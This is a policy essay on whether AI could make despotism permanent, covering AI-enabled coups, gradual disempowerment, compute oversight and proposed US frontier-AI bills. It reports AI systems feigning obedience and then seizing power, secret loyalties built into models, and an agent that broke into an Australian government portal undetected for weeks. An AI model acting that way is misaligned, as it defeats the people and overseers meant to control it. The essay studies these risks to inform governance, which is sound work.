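Twentieth-century totalitarian governments, which tried to remake how people thought and behaved, killed over 100 million civilians, according to the economist Bryan Caplan's "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). But the largest of these governments did not last. Hitler's fell after less than thirteen years, and the killing in the Soviet Union and China dropped sharply after Stalin and Mao died. Even in Cambodia, where the Khmer Rouge killed the largest share of the population, three quarters of the people survived.

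If despotism always ends within a lifetime or two, the survivors can rebuild. Lock-in, a political arrangement so hard to reverse that it may last indefinitely, would take that chance away. Every later generation would live under the same rule, and if it covered the whole world, nobody outside could help. Caplan therefore thinks that totalitarianism counts as a global catastrophic risk only if it can last. He suggests that an eternity of it might be worse than extinction. Even if that comparison is wrong, a despotism somewhat milder than Stalin's could do more harm than his did if it lasted a thousand years.

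### How dictatorships end

Most dictators who lose power against their will lose it to people close to them. Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) examined 303 rulers who lost power between 1946 and 2008 in ways their own systems did not provide for.

| What ended the dictator's rule | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
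| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

The count leaves out rulers who died in office or handed over power under the regime's own rules.

A dictatorship often survives its dictator's fall. When Islamists killed Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, a member of his inner circle, took over and the regime continued. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, studied 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. Only about 45 percent of leadership changes ended the regime, and fewer than a quarter brought democracy. More than half of the regimes that ended gave way to another autocracy.

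Whether democracy follows a ruler's fall depends heavily on how the ruler falls. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2014), in *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt*, found that democracy followed 45 percent of revolts but only 10 percent of coups. They also found that revolts had become more common since the Cold War, while military coups had fallen from about half of autocrats' exits from power in the 1960s and 1970s to under 10 percent. HeraldNet's *It's a free country — for 21 percent of the world* reports that coups have since increased again, so a trend over two decades is weak evidence about the next century.

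Estimates of how long regimes last depend partly on what researchers count as the end of a regime. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) counts smaller changes of rules than Geddes and colleagues do. It identifies 925 regimes in the countries and years for which Geddes and colleagues found 280 autocratic regimes and 207 democratic periods. In Iran, for example, it counts the 1953 coup as a break, while Geddes and colleagues treat the monarchy as one regime until 1979. An Iranian might care more that neither the coup nor the revolution led to a lasting democracy.

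With either method, permanence would be very different from the past. Geddes and colleagues found that about 13 percent of military regimes and 2 percent of monarchies collapse in a given year. If these annual risks stayed constant, they would add up as follows.

| Yearly chance that the regime ends | Even odds of ending within | Chance of lasting 50 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
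| 13% (military regimes) | 5 years | 0.1% | Practically zero |
| 2% (monarchies) | 34 years | 36% | 2 in a billion |
| 0.2% | 346 years | 90% | 14% |
| 0.07% | 990 years | 97% | 50% |

To have even odds of lasting a millennium, a regime would need a yearly risk of collapse almost thirty times lower than that of the monarchies, the most durable type. AI would have to almost eliminate several of the usual ways regimes end, and keep doing so the whole time. Somewhat better policing would not be enough. A despotism could outlast everyone now alive with a much smaller reduction in risk, and most people would still consider that a bad outcome.

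### Coups and revolts when machines obey

Insiders bring down so many dictators because no dictator can rule alone. Svolik argues that rulers depend on allies such as generals and party leaders, whose only effective protection is the threat to remove the ruler. Some rulers gradually gain so much power that their allies can no longer make that threat. Stalin, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi all reached this position, and their inner circles never removed them. Stalin's rule ended with a stroke, Saddam Hussein's with a foreign invasion and Gaddafi's with an uprising.

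Revolts often depend on insiders too, especially armed ones. In December 1989 about 100,000 people turned against Romania's dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, at a rally his own government had called. He ordered the security forces to disperse them, but protests spread and the army refused to keep using force. Within days the new authorities had tried and shot him. Syria's Bashar al-Assad had a feared secret police, and his family had ruled for five decades. But he fell in December 2024 after his soldiers gave way to a rebel advance in under two weeks.

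Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers what would happen if AI systems that obeyed one person replaced the soldiers, officials and workers a ruler needs. There would be no officers to refuse to fire on a crowd, and a general strike would not stop the economy. The ruler could later dismiss the allies who had helped in the takeover. In Svolik's terms, any ruler with such a workforce could become as secure from close allies as Stalin was.

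The same change could bring a despot to power in a democracy. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. These people might openly obtain AI systems that put their orders above the law, have someone build a secret loyalty to them into AI systems, or keep the most capable systems for themselves.

All of this requires AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as military planning, and robots that can do a soldier's physical work. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour to run in 2025, and that mass production could cut this to below $1. A low price would not make robots reliable in a street battle, so replacing soldiers is a more distant prospect than replacing office staff.

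Partial automation could make coups easier for a while. A ruler with a half-automated army still needs people to maintain the machines and update their software. The ruler would have fewer people to watch than in a conventional army, but each could do more damage, and an engineer with the right access might not need any troops to seize power. The coup could then give someone else a nearly complete system of control. Anyone assessing a state should therefore ask how many people would have to cooperate before an unlawful order to use force took effect, and whether that number is falling.

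### Successors who stop believing

Even a ruler whom nobody can remove will eventually die. Caplan considers succession the main weakness of totalitarian government. Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, kept the basic structure of the state but killed far fewer people and released most of the forced labourers. His colleagues removed him in 1964 and stopped public discussion of the Party's past, but did not bring back mass killing. By 1985 it was hard to find a trustworthy veteran of the Stalin years, and the leadership chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, whose limited reforms got out of control. In China, Deng Xiaoping began to dismantle Mao's system within a few years of Mao's death.

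Caplan argues that totalitarian rule in the Soviet Union and China was most secure when it worked worst, while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people. This contradicts the common explanation that these systems ended because they had stopped working. Reform came later, in comparatively good times, because new leaders were unwilling to keep accepting the harm. He thinks they had lost faith mainly because they could compare their countries with freer ones. Senior officials travelled abroad and saw that people there were richer and happier.

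A totalitarian government faces a dilemma over contact with the outside world. If it allows contact, its future leaders may start to doubt the system. If it cuts off contact, it stops learning from other countries and falls behind, until a foreign power can remove it at little risk.

North Korea is a difficult case for the second half of the argument. It has kept its people isolated since 1948 and passed power through three generations of one family. It has become much poorer than its democratic neighbor, South Korea, but nuclear weapons and Chinese support make it dangerous for anyone to remove its government.

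Caplan expects better surveillance of the public to add little, because the post-Stalin Soviet government kept people afraid by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. He worries more about technology that finds secret doubters inside the ruling party or makes successors unnecessary. His examples are brain scans, drugs that make people docile, genetic selection and treatments that keep a ruler alive for centuries.

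Caplan wrote long before today's language models, which might do part of this work. A model could compare everything an official had written over twenty years and look for signs of doubt. Kuran's work on faked support suggests that it would have trouble with people who had learned to hide their views, and ambitious officials have the most practice at this. Forethought raises the more extreme possibility that rulers could leave behind AI systems to keep pursuing their goals. Those systems would have to apply a dead ruler's wishes to situations nobody had foreseen, and no one would have the authority to correct them.

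AI could also discourage reform by living rulers. Smith (2022), a political scientist at New York University, tests a theory in which a leader who mainly fears a revolt widens the group that holds power to win more support, which leads towards democracy. A leader who mainly fears a coup narrows that group. Both fears may grow when others believe the leader's health is failing. If AI made revolts hopeless but left coups possible, rulers would have a stronger incentive to concentrate power rather than share it.

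Caplan's account rests on little historical evidence. He admits that the eastern European governments fell so close together in time that they count as roughly one case, and that nobody knows who would have followed Hitler. He also points out that ordinary authoritarian governments, which want obedience without trying to remake people, have lasted much longer. Many offer a reasonable standard of living, so their officials can visit Paris without losing faith in their own system. An AI-backed despotism might last longest if it kept people comfortable and mostly left them alone.

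### Rivals abroad

Other countries are a strong reason to doubt that a despotism could become permanent. A rival can defeat a despot in war, as the Allies defeated Hitler, though foreign intervention caused only 16 of the 303 falls from power that Svolik counted. Rivals may do more by giving refuge to exiles and showing that people can live differently.

Caplan concludes that totalitarianism would last longest under a world government. Such a government could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anyone, and its officials would have no better country to visit. A world divided among a few totalitarian states would be almost as stable, as long as none of them liberalised. He warns that fear of other disasters could lead people to create a world government, which might later become totalitarian. This challenges Bostrom's case for global governance. Bostrom suggested to him that a democratic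 world government might protect people better than the present system does. Caplan answered that if it failed, no free country would be left to undo the damage.

The world is far from having a single government. V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, but the autocracies have 74 percent of the world's people. For comparison with foreign countries to weaken a despotism, free countries must also look better. If a despotic state became richer than its democratic neighbours, visits abroad might strengthen its officials' faith in their own system.

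AI could weaken this objection if one country gained an overwhelming lead. Forethought thinks very rapid AI progress could let the leading country dominate all others, and whoever seized power there could then control the world. Bostrom had raised a similar possibility with Caplan, who found it highly implausible that anyone could keep such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough.

Recent experience supports Caplan, because competitors have usually matched the best AI models within months. But a lead of a few months would matter more if AI began to improve itself very quickly. Even then, the leader would have to disarm other nuclear powers without suffering a catastrophic attack, so nuclear weapons could protect the last democracies as they protect North Korea's government.

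### A state that no longer needs its people

Governments could stop depending on their citizens without anyone planning a takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states have served their citizens partly because they needed them. Governments wanted educated workers, taxpayers and motivated soldiers, so they had reasons to provide schools and extend political rights. Even autocrats needed people to staff the police, and could not treat those people's families too badly.

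AI could weaken each of these ties. If machines did most of the work, governments would get more of their revenue from AI companies' profits and less from wages. Automated police and armies would reduce the need for willing recruits. Officials might also use AI to draft and interpret laws, which could become too complicated for citizens to challenge without AI of their own. Governments could still hold elections, but they would lose less by ignoring the results.

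Kulveit and colleagues think competition would push states in this direction, because a country that kept people in these jobs could fall behind one that didn't. They also think the obvious remedy, taxing AI and sharing the money, might keep everyone fed but still leave citizens unable to bargain, because they would depend on the state for their income while the state no longer needed their taxes.

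The main historical comparison is with rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their people. Such governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and citizens who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say. Oil wealth doesn't always lead to this outcome, since Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large reserves in 1969 and remains one. But Norway also kept taxing its people heavily and employing them, so its experience doesn't show what happens when a democracy no longer needs its citizens' work.

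Governments' motives for expanding schooling were often less benevolent than the argument implies. Agustina Paglayan, whose work Kulveit and colleagues cite, found that rulers in Europe and Latin America often expanded primary education after internal conflicts because they wanted children to learn obedience. Rulers who depended on their people had a reason to invest in them, but not always a reason to give them power. People also won rights by organising, which requires some bargaining power but is distinct from it.

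States still depend on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of US GDP at about 60 percent, roughly the same as a century ago. Someone assessing a state can track this share over time, along with how much of the government's revenue comes from ordinary households and how many people its army and police employ. A fall in all three would mean that citizens were losing leverage, even if elections still took place on schedule.

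### Automation could ruin the economy that keeps people quiet

Many authoritarian governments win acceptance by providing growth and jobs, and AI might destroy the jobs. Djuve and colleagues studied more than 1,900 regimes since 1789 and found that they were more likely to break down when incomes were low or growth was weak. Low income was especially closely linked to popular uprisings. If a government automated its factories and offices before it automated its police, it could face millions of angry unemployed people while still relying on human officers, some with unemployed relatives.

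AI could also make the economy grow very quickly, and a ruler could share some of the proceeds, as Gulf monarchies share oil income. The economic evidence suggests that this would make the regime more durable. The famines under Stalin and Mao also show that poverty alone does not bring down a ruler whose officials and soldiers stay loyal. Unemployment is therefore most dangerous to a despot during the transition, while people can still refuse orders.

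### AI systems may be unreliable servants

A ruler who replaces people with AI has to trust the AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that a plotter might use AI systems that only pretend to obey, and that the coup might succeed until those systems seized power themselves. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* argues more generally that people who attempt a coup with AI have to give it the means to take over, and can't easily use other people to control it.

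OpenAI took weeks to discover that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government portal in 2026, even though its skilled staff were free to report the problem. A despot who had dismissed most officials and frightened the rest would have fewer ways to learn of such a breach. Less dramatic failures could help citizens more, because if automated police kept making mistakes or breaking down, the ruler would have to bring back people, who could refuse orders again.

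However, if a despot lost control to AI, the public would not regain power. This risk is a good reason to doubt that a particular ruler could stay in charge for centuries, but it gives little reason to expect freedom afterwards. It might deter a cautious ruler from automating the army, but a ruler who expects a coup soon may decide that the machines are the smaller risk.

### Rulers will still misread their societies

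Even with better surveillance, false alarms and hidden opposition still make societies hard to understand. Rulers also misjudge foreign countries. Caplan writes that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Germany was about to invade, and that Hitler ensured his own defeat by declaring war on the United States. Both men had so much power that their personal errors became national policy.

Such mistakes are most dangerous to a ruler who has strong enemies and needs human soldiers. Hitler's misjudgement ended his government because the Allies could exploit it. A world government could make terrible mistakes for centuries without anyone invading. A surprise uprising would also be less dangerous to a ruler whose machines would fire on any crowd. This objection to permanence is therefore strong today, but it would weaken if foreign rivals disappeared or automated forces became reliable.

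### Caplan's 5 percent

Caplan estimates a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He also estimates the chance under particular conditions.

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Cheap genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening under extensive government regulation | 10% |
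| The number of countries does not fall in the next thousand years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

These numbers are one economist's judgement, and Caplan says they involve guesswork. He did not calculate them from a model or from past cases. There has never been a world government, and no modern dictatorship has lasted two centuries. The estimate also dates from 2008, and the chapter mentions AI only in a footnote. The same 5 percent appears in Econlib (2008), but Caplan wrote that blog post too, so it isn't a second opinion.

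Caplan's estimates are consistent with each other. If every outcome other than a single country carried only the 0.1 percent risk, the chance of a single country would have to be about 20 percent for the average risk to reach 5 percent. If the other outcomes were riskier, that chance would be lower. His 25 percent risk under a single country also requires a totalitarian world government to be extremely stable. If a world government had a 50 percent chance of turning totalitarian, it would then need a 50 percent chance of lasting a thousand years, which takes a yearly risk of collapse of about 0.07 percent.

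Kulveit and colleagues call the risk from gradual disempowerment substantial, and Forethought calls the risk of extreme harm from AI-enabled coups significant. Those descriptions are even harder to check than a numerical estimate. Caplan's conditional estimates are more useful than his headline figure because they depend on the number of countries, which people can observe. He thinks the danger would be 250 times greater with only one country than if the number of countries never fell. V-Dem still counts 179.

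## Choosing powers and limits for a government in between

Caplan's estimates are a reason to keep the world divided into many countries, but each of those countries still has to deal with dangerous technology. A government that is neither weak nor despotic needs to learn more about frontier AI, decide faster and enforce its decisions. Most ways of doing this also give it more power over people in general.

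A simple test of a new power is whether officials could use it, unchanged, against someone who had merely annoyed them. The health codes in Henan failed this test. Accounts of nuclear material pass it, because inspectors can't use records of where plutonium is kept to find out who goes to protests.

Few powers pass that easily, so a government also has to consider which of the four jobs each power helps with: knowing what is happening, deciding in time, enforcing the decision and accepting limits.

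| Option | Jobs it helps with | Cost in liberty | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on AI chips and other scarce inputs | Knowing, enforcing | Low: large buyers give up some commercial privacy | Smuggling, cheaper training methods, downloadable models |
| Rules for a few large developers | Knowing, enforcing | Low for the public, but officials gain influence over what models say | Foreign or smaller developers fall outside the rules |
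| Structured transparency | Knowing, accepting limits | Depends on the question officials ask | False data, or an abusive question |
| Short emergency orders that a court must confirm | Deciding, enforcing, accepting limits | A developer may lose weeks of sales | Endless renewals, or judges who always agree |
| Separate bodies for watching and acting | Accepting limits | None | Warnings don't reach the people who could act |
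| Logged searches | Accepting limits | Very low | Nobody reads the logs |
| Expiry dates | Accepting limits | None | Automatic renewal |
| Technical staff for the legislature | Knowing, accepting limits | None | Legislators ignore them or cut their budget |
| Government AI that refuses unlawful orders | Accepting limits | Low, unless its maker decides what is unlawful | Wrong refusals, or a ruler who switches models |
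| General surveillance, for comparison | Knowing, enforcing | Very high | Abuse, and too many false alarms |

### Watching chips and developers instead of everyone

Training a frontier model takes so much equipment that a government can look for the equipment and leave the public alone. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, manages roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. California's law starts at 10²⁶ operations. To finish that many in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, a developer would need

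10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips

With cooling and other equipment, these chips would draw about 45 megawatts, as much as 37,000 American homes use. Newer chips are faster, so a developer would need fewer, but the site would still be hard to hide. Chip sellers can report large orders, cloud companies can check who is renting thousands of chips, and inspectors can then visit the developer.

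Lawmakers can narrow the rules further by adding financial thresholds. Quartz (2026) reports that a framework Anthropic published in June would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but only if the company earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. About 3,200 of the same chips could reach 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, so smaller companies would be exempt in large part because of the financial thresholds.

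This approach takes little privacy from the public, but it makes a few companies easy to pressure. An official who can delay a model on safety grounds can hint that the delay would be shorter if the model's answers were more favorable to the president. China already uses one set of tests for both dangerous and politically unwelcome answers. A law can reduce this danger by listing the risks a regulator may consider and excluding the political views expressed in a model's answers.

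Chip controls also miss some of what they are meant to catch. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes hearings in December at which members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips going to China through a company called Megaspeed. He said he had not known about it. Better training methods weaken the controls more gradually, because each year a developer can build a model of a given ability with fewer chips, so a fixed threshold catches less.

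Once someone releases a capable model for download, chip controls can no longer stop people from having it, but they can still limit how much one person does with it. Running a single copy may take one good computer, but running 10,000 agents at once takes a data centre, and a cloud company can notice a customer using its data centre to attack hospitals. For harm that needs only one copy, such as advice on making a virus, controls on the developer only give the government a few months to repair software and tighten checks on DNA orders.

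### How to get an answer without holding the data

Inspectors often need one fact from a large collection of private records. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses "structured transparency" to describe systems that enforce agreed rules about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with it. A secret ballot is an old example, since everyone learns the result but nobody learns how a neighbour voted. A bomb-sniffing dog can also clear a suitcase without anyone seeing its contents.

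Ordinary records make this difficult because anyone who receives a copy can reuse it, as immigration officers could after the US tax agency gave them addresses. Records also bundle facts together, so a driving licence shown to prove someone's age also reveals their name and address. And an inspector who sees everything to prevent abuse could also misuse that access.

Cryptography can help with all three. Suppose a country inspects any company that has bought more than 10,000 advanced chips. One company has split its order among three sellers, which sold it 4,000, 3,500 and 3,000 chips. The sellers don't want to reveal their sales to the government or to one another. They can still find the total with a technique called secure multi-party computation:

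1. Each seller splits its figure into three random-looking numbers that add up to it. All the sums keep only the last five digits, so 104,000 counts as 4,000.
2. The seller sends one number to each of three computers. The regulator runs one, a court runs another and a privacy organisation runs the third.
3. Each computer adds up the numbers it has received.
4. The three operators publish their sums and add them together.

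| | Regulator's computer | Court's computer | Privacy organisation's computer | Total (last five digits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First seller | 61,204 | 15,870 | 26,926 | 4,000 |
| Second seller | 8,315 | 92,041 | 3,144 | 3,500 |
| Third seller | 45,190 | 70,608 | 87,202 | 3,000 |
| Sum | 14,709 | 78,519 | 17,272 | 10,500 |

The total is above 10,000, so inspectors visit the buyer. Even if two operators secretly combined their numbers, they could not work out what any one seller had sold, because the missing number could be anything.

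Trask and colleagues list five things that such a system may need. Splitting the figures provides only the first, input privacy. If there were only two sellers, each could still subtract its own sales from the published total and learn the other's. A longer calculation can avoid this by revealing only whether the total is above 10,000 (output privacy). A seller could also lie about its sales, so the system might require shipping records that the chip manufacturer has digitally signed (input verification). The operators also need to prove that they did the sums correctly (output verification).

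The last requirement, flow governance, concerns who can change the question. In the example, the regulator cannot start a new calculation unless the court and the privacy organisation take part. That protection disappears if the government can replace both of them. The mathematics works equally well for a bad question, so the same three computers could find everyone who had given more than $100 to the opposition. Trask and colleagues accept this and call the tools "morally agnostic".

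### What is already in use

Some of these techniques have been in use for years. In 2017 more than 100 employers in the Boston area used secure multi-party computation to measure the pay gap between men and women without revealing any employer's payroll. Several American states issue digital driving licences, held on phones, that can prove the holder is over 21 and reveal nothing else. SecureDNA, a free screening service, compares DNA orders with a list of dangerous sequences in scrambled form, so the service does not see a customer's design and the customer cannot read the list. Its developers reported in 2024 that they had tested it on 67 million base pairs of DNA from suppliers in the United States, Europe and China.

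Britain's Covid-19 app is the best comparison with Henan. Nearby phones exchanged random codes over Bluetooth. When someone tested positive and agreed to share their codes, other people's phones checked for a match themselves, so the government never held a list of who had met whom. A study in *Nature* estimated that the app prevented between 284,000 and 594,000 infections in its first three months. Officials couldn't have used the app to keep a protester off a train, but they also couldn't check whether the people it warned stayed at home, because they didn't know who those people were. Giving up enforcement to protect privacy was reasonable for this disease but might not be for a deadlier one.

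For frontier AI, most of this is still a proposal. An inspector might want to test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the tests to the developer. OpenMined, an organisation that several of Trask's co-authors belong to, has tried this on secure hardware with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, but with a small public model instead of a frontier one. Researchers have also proposed chips that could prove how a developer had used them without revealing the model. Some methods of computing on encrypted data are still far slower than ordinary computing, which is a serious problem for models that are already expensive to run. A government that needs to inspect a developer this year will have to send people and trust them with some secrets.

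### Rules for the people who watch

Germany limits its domestic intelligence agency by giving it no police powers. The agency can watch extremists but cannot arrest anyone, and the constitutional court has restricted when it may pass personal data to the police. The Allies insisted on this separation in 1949, with the Gestapo in mind. Its drawback became clear to Germans when a neo-Nazi group murdered ten people between 2000 and 2007 while police and intelligence offices failed to combine what they knew. Aum Shinrikyo benefited from similar gaps between agencies in Japan. A country that separates its agencies therefore needs a rule about which warnings they must share and how quickly.

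Records of searches help if somebody outside the agency reads them. In Estonia, people can check on a government website which public bodies have looked up their data, with exceptions for some investigations. A doctor or police officer who looks up a former partner therefore risks being caught by the person with the most reason to complain. This works less well for secret surveillance, where a judge or parliamentary inspector has to read the log instead. An assessor can ask how many officials lost their jobs over improper searches last year, because a total of zero in a large country probably means that nobody is checking.

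Expiry dates force a legislature to reconsider a power, but they make more sense for the powers that intrude most on people than for inspectors, who should have steady funding. Britain did roughly this in the pandemic, when most of the emergency powers in its 2020 Coronavirus Act expired after two years. A June 2026 draft of an American AI bill would have put the deadline on the inspectors instead. The Cato Institute points out that the draft would have ended all its provisions for the federal testing centre after three years.

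Legislators also need experts who don't work for the government that the legislature is checking. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until 1995, when a new majority closed it to save about $22 million a year. Congress has since rebuilt some of this expertise in its audit office. Without such experts, a committee that wants to know whether a classified AI system works has to ask the agency that bought it or the company that sold it.

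### Government AI that refuses unlawful orders

If AI systems replace soldiers and officials who might have refused a criminal order, one remedy is to design the systems to refuse such orders. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe and colleagues propose that designers make AI agents obey core parts of constitutional and criminal law even when users order otherwise, and that governments consider requiring this wherever the stakes are high.

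The strongest objection is that this lets a company or a machine overrule elected officials. The company that trains the model could write its own politics into the definition of "unlawful". Even an honest company would have trouble defining it, because the law is often unclear until a court has ruled. In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, two federal courts reached opposite results within a month. An AI system that refused every order of doubtful legality would be doing the judges' job without their training or accountability.

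Wrong refusals would be common too. Suppose a government's AI agents receive ten million requests a day, 100 of them unlawful. A model that refuses 90 percent of the unlawful requests and only one in 10,000 of the lawful ones would make 90 correct refusals and about 1,000 wrong ones, so officials would soon get used to overriding the model.

These problems are a good reason to keep the list of refusals short and to have the legislature write it. The list might include firing on peaceful crowds, changing election results and compiling secret files on judges or journalists. Soldiers in many countries already have a duty to refuse obviously criminal orders, and few people think this gives soldiers control of the army. The model should only decline the order and report it to a judge, and should not act to stop the official. The official could still ask human staff to carry out the order, but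 would have to persuade them.

A ruler could get around this by switching to a model without the list. To make that harder, a court or the legislature's technical staff could test the approved model and keep a digital fingerprint of its weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. Inspectors could then check that the army was running the same model. This would expose a secret replacement, but it would not reveal a hidden loyalty that the original tests had missed, and it would fail if the ruler refused to let the inspectors in.

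### What Congress is considering

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI, and Anthropic had circulated its own draft bill. All four would involve the Commerce Department, but they divide power differently.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has changed the most. It grew out of a June draft called the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) considered that draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. A July version, introduced by the Republican Jay Obernolte with Trahan's support, still overrode state laws on frontier AI. Trahan's latest revision does not override stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to it.

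Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November and had a discussion draft by early December. The SAFE AI Act was the only one of the three proposals in Congress with formal support from both parties.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | Anthropic's draft |
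|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Private evaluators who certify themselves |
| Who decides | The government can block dangerous models | The government must approve a model before release | The Commerce Secretary can block a release | A federal court, if Commerce asks |
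| What proof it takes | Evidence of danger, with no binding federal safety standards | The developer has to win approval | Failure to meet federal standards, or unacceptable danger | A detailed case that convinces the court |
| Who checks the regulator | Courts, under general administrative law | Courts, under general administrative law | Courts, with a promise of due process | The court decides every question afresh |
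| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force | Many would lose their force |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, which would cover agents like the one that broke into the Australian Medicare portal. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against others. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models gained new abilities and require people to oversee the work, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. But most of these measures would start only after 18 months, while the emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes this power in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)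 as a targeted one for "serious and immediate danger".

Anthropic's draft puts the burden on the government. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court would owe no deference to the Commerce Department or to the independent evaluators, and it would have to weigh the harm to the developer, users and the public from blocking a model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thinks it could make dangerous models harder to block than they are now. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the language on state laws.

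The draft looks better to someone who worries about unchecked power. After its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic had reason to fear that an official might misuse a power to block models. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had called for both a government able to block dangerous models and protection from "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power". The October draft provides much more of that protection than of the power to block models.

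How much proof to demand depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose that delaying a model for a month costs $1 billion, and that the delay would prevent a disaster costing $1 trillion if the model is in fact dangerous. The delay is then worthwhile if the chance of danger is above

$1 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 0.1 percent

A court that required danger to be more likely than not would release the model even if the chance of danger were 49 percent. That standard is far too high for a short delay. But the same calculation lets a regulator justify almost any order by imagining a large enough disaster, so a low standard of proof is safe only for orders that end quickly. Federal courts already work this way with restraining orders issued before the other side is heard, which normally expire after 14 days. Congress could let the regulator halt a model immediately on modest evidence and require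 it to publish its reasons. The order would expire after two weeks unless a judge found stronger evidence. Any of the four proposals could include this without changing its basic structure.

### Who tests the models, and who controls the testers

The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts both depend on private testers. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that AI changes too fast for fixed rules, and that a competitive market of verifiers would keep up better. In a comment on Anthropic's draft, quoted by Hashim, Charlie Bullock says that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks selling mortgage bonds chose and paid the agencies that rated them. Licensing reduces the danger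 because a lenient auditor can lose its licence. The July version of the FRONTIER Act required licences, but Anthropic's draft has neither licences nor standards for evaluators.

With so few developers, the government could do the testing itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry. It also warns that a rule requiring tests before release depends on the agency's capacity to carry them out. The federal testing centre's current budget of $10 million a year is $2 million per lab, too little to pay for a permanent team of evaluators with serious computing power at each one. The SAFE AI Act's approach has a precedent in American nuclear regulation. Regulators have long stationed full-time inspectors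 at power plants, and they move inspectors after some years to keep them from growing too close to the operators.

The regulator's own independence has received less attention. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) says the July version created an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules, license the testers and receive incident reports. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, apparently without a Senate vote. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, notes that the bill set up the whole office in a single line among its definitions. An official with so little independence could be pressured to approve a favoured company's model or delay a critic's. Fixed terms would help, though less than they once seemed to, since President Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission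 in 2025 before the member's term ended. Regular public reports and a right for Congress's own experts to see the test results would be harder to evade.

The government would still be involved in the field if all these bills were voted down. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach to releases, and that a White House group has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. A statute could replace these informal demands with a written standard of proof and a right of appeal. This would give the government clearer authority and less freedom to abuse it.

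### A stronger state or dispersed power

Even a good law leaves open how much power over AI any one institution should hold. Samuel Hammond wants a more capable state because he fears that private organisations, whose leaders voters can't remove, will otherwise take over its work. In the framework he developed with Bullock and colleagues, governments would adopt AI under meaningful human oversight, with privacy technologies and new forms of citizen participation as safeguards. This is the best answer to failures like the unread warning in Australia. Its weakness is that an agency can buy AI in a year, while courts and civic groups may take decades to grow strong enough to check how it's used.

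In *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, starts from the opposite danger, that power will become too concentrated. He recalls the hobbyists of the 1970s who wanted small, cheap computers so that large companies and the military would not control computing. AI has so far moved the other way, towards larger models in larger data centres. Barak thinks power could become concentrated by default, but that people can choose otherwise. He writes that "No party should have a monopoly on intelligence", and he applies this to governments, safety-minded companies and AI itself.

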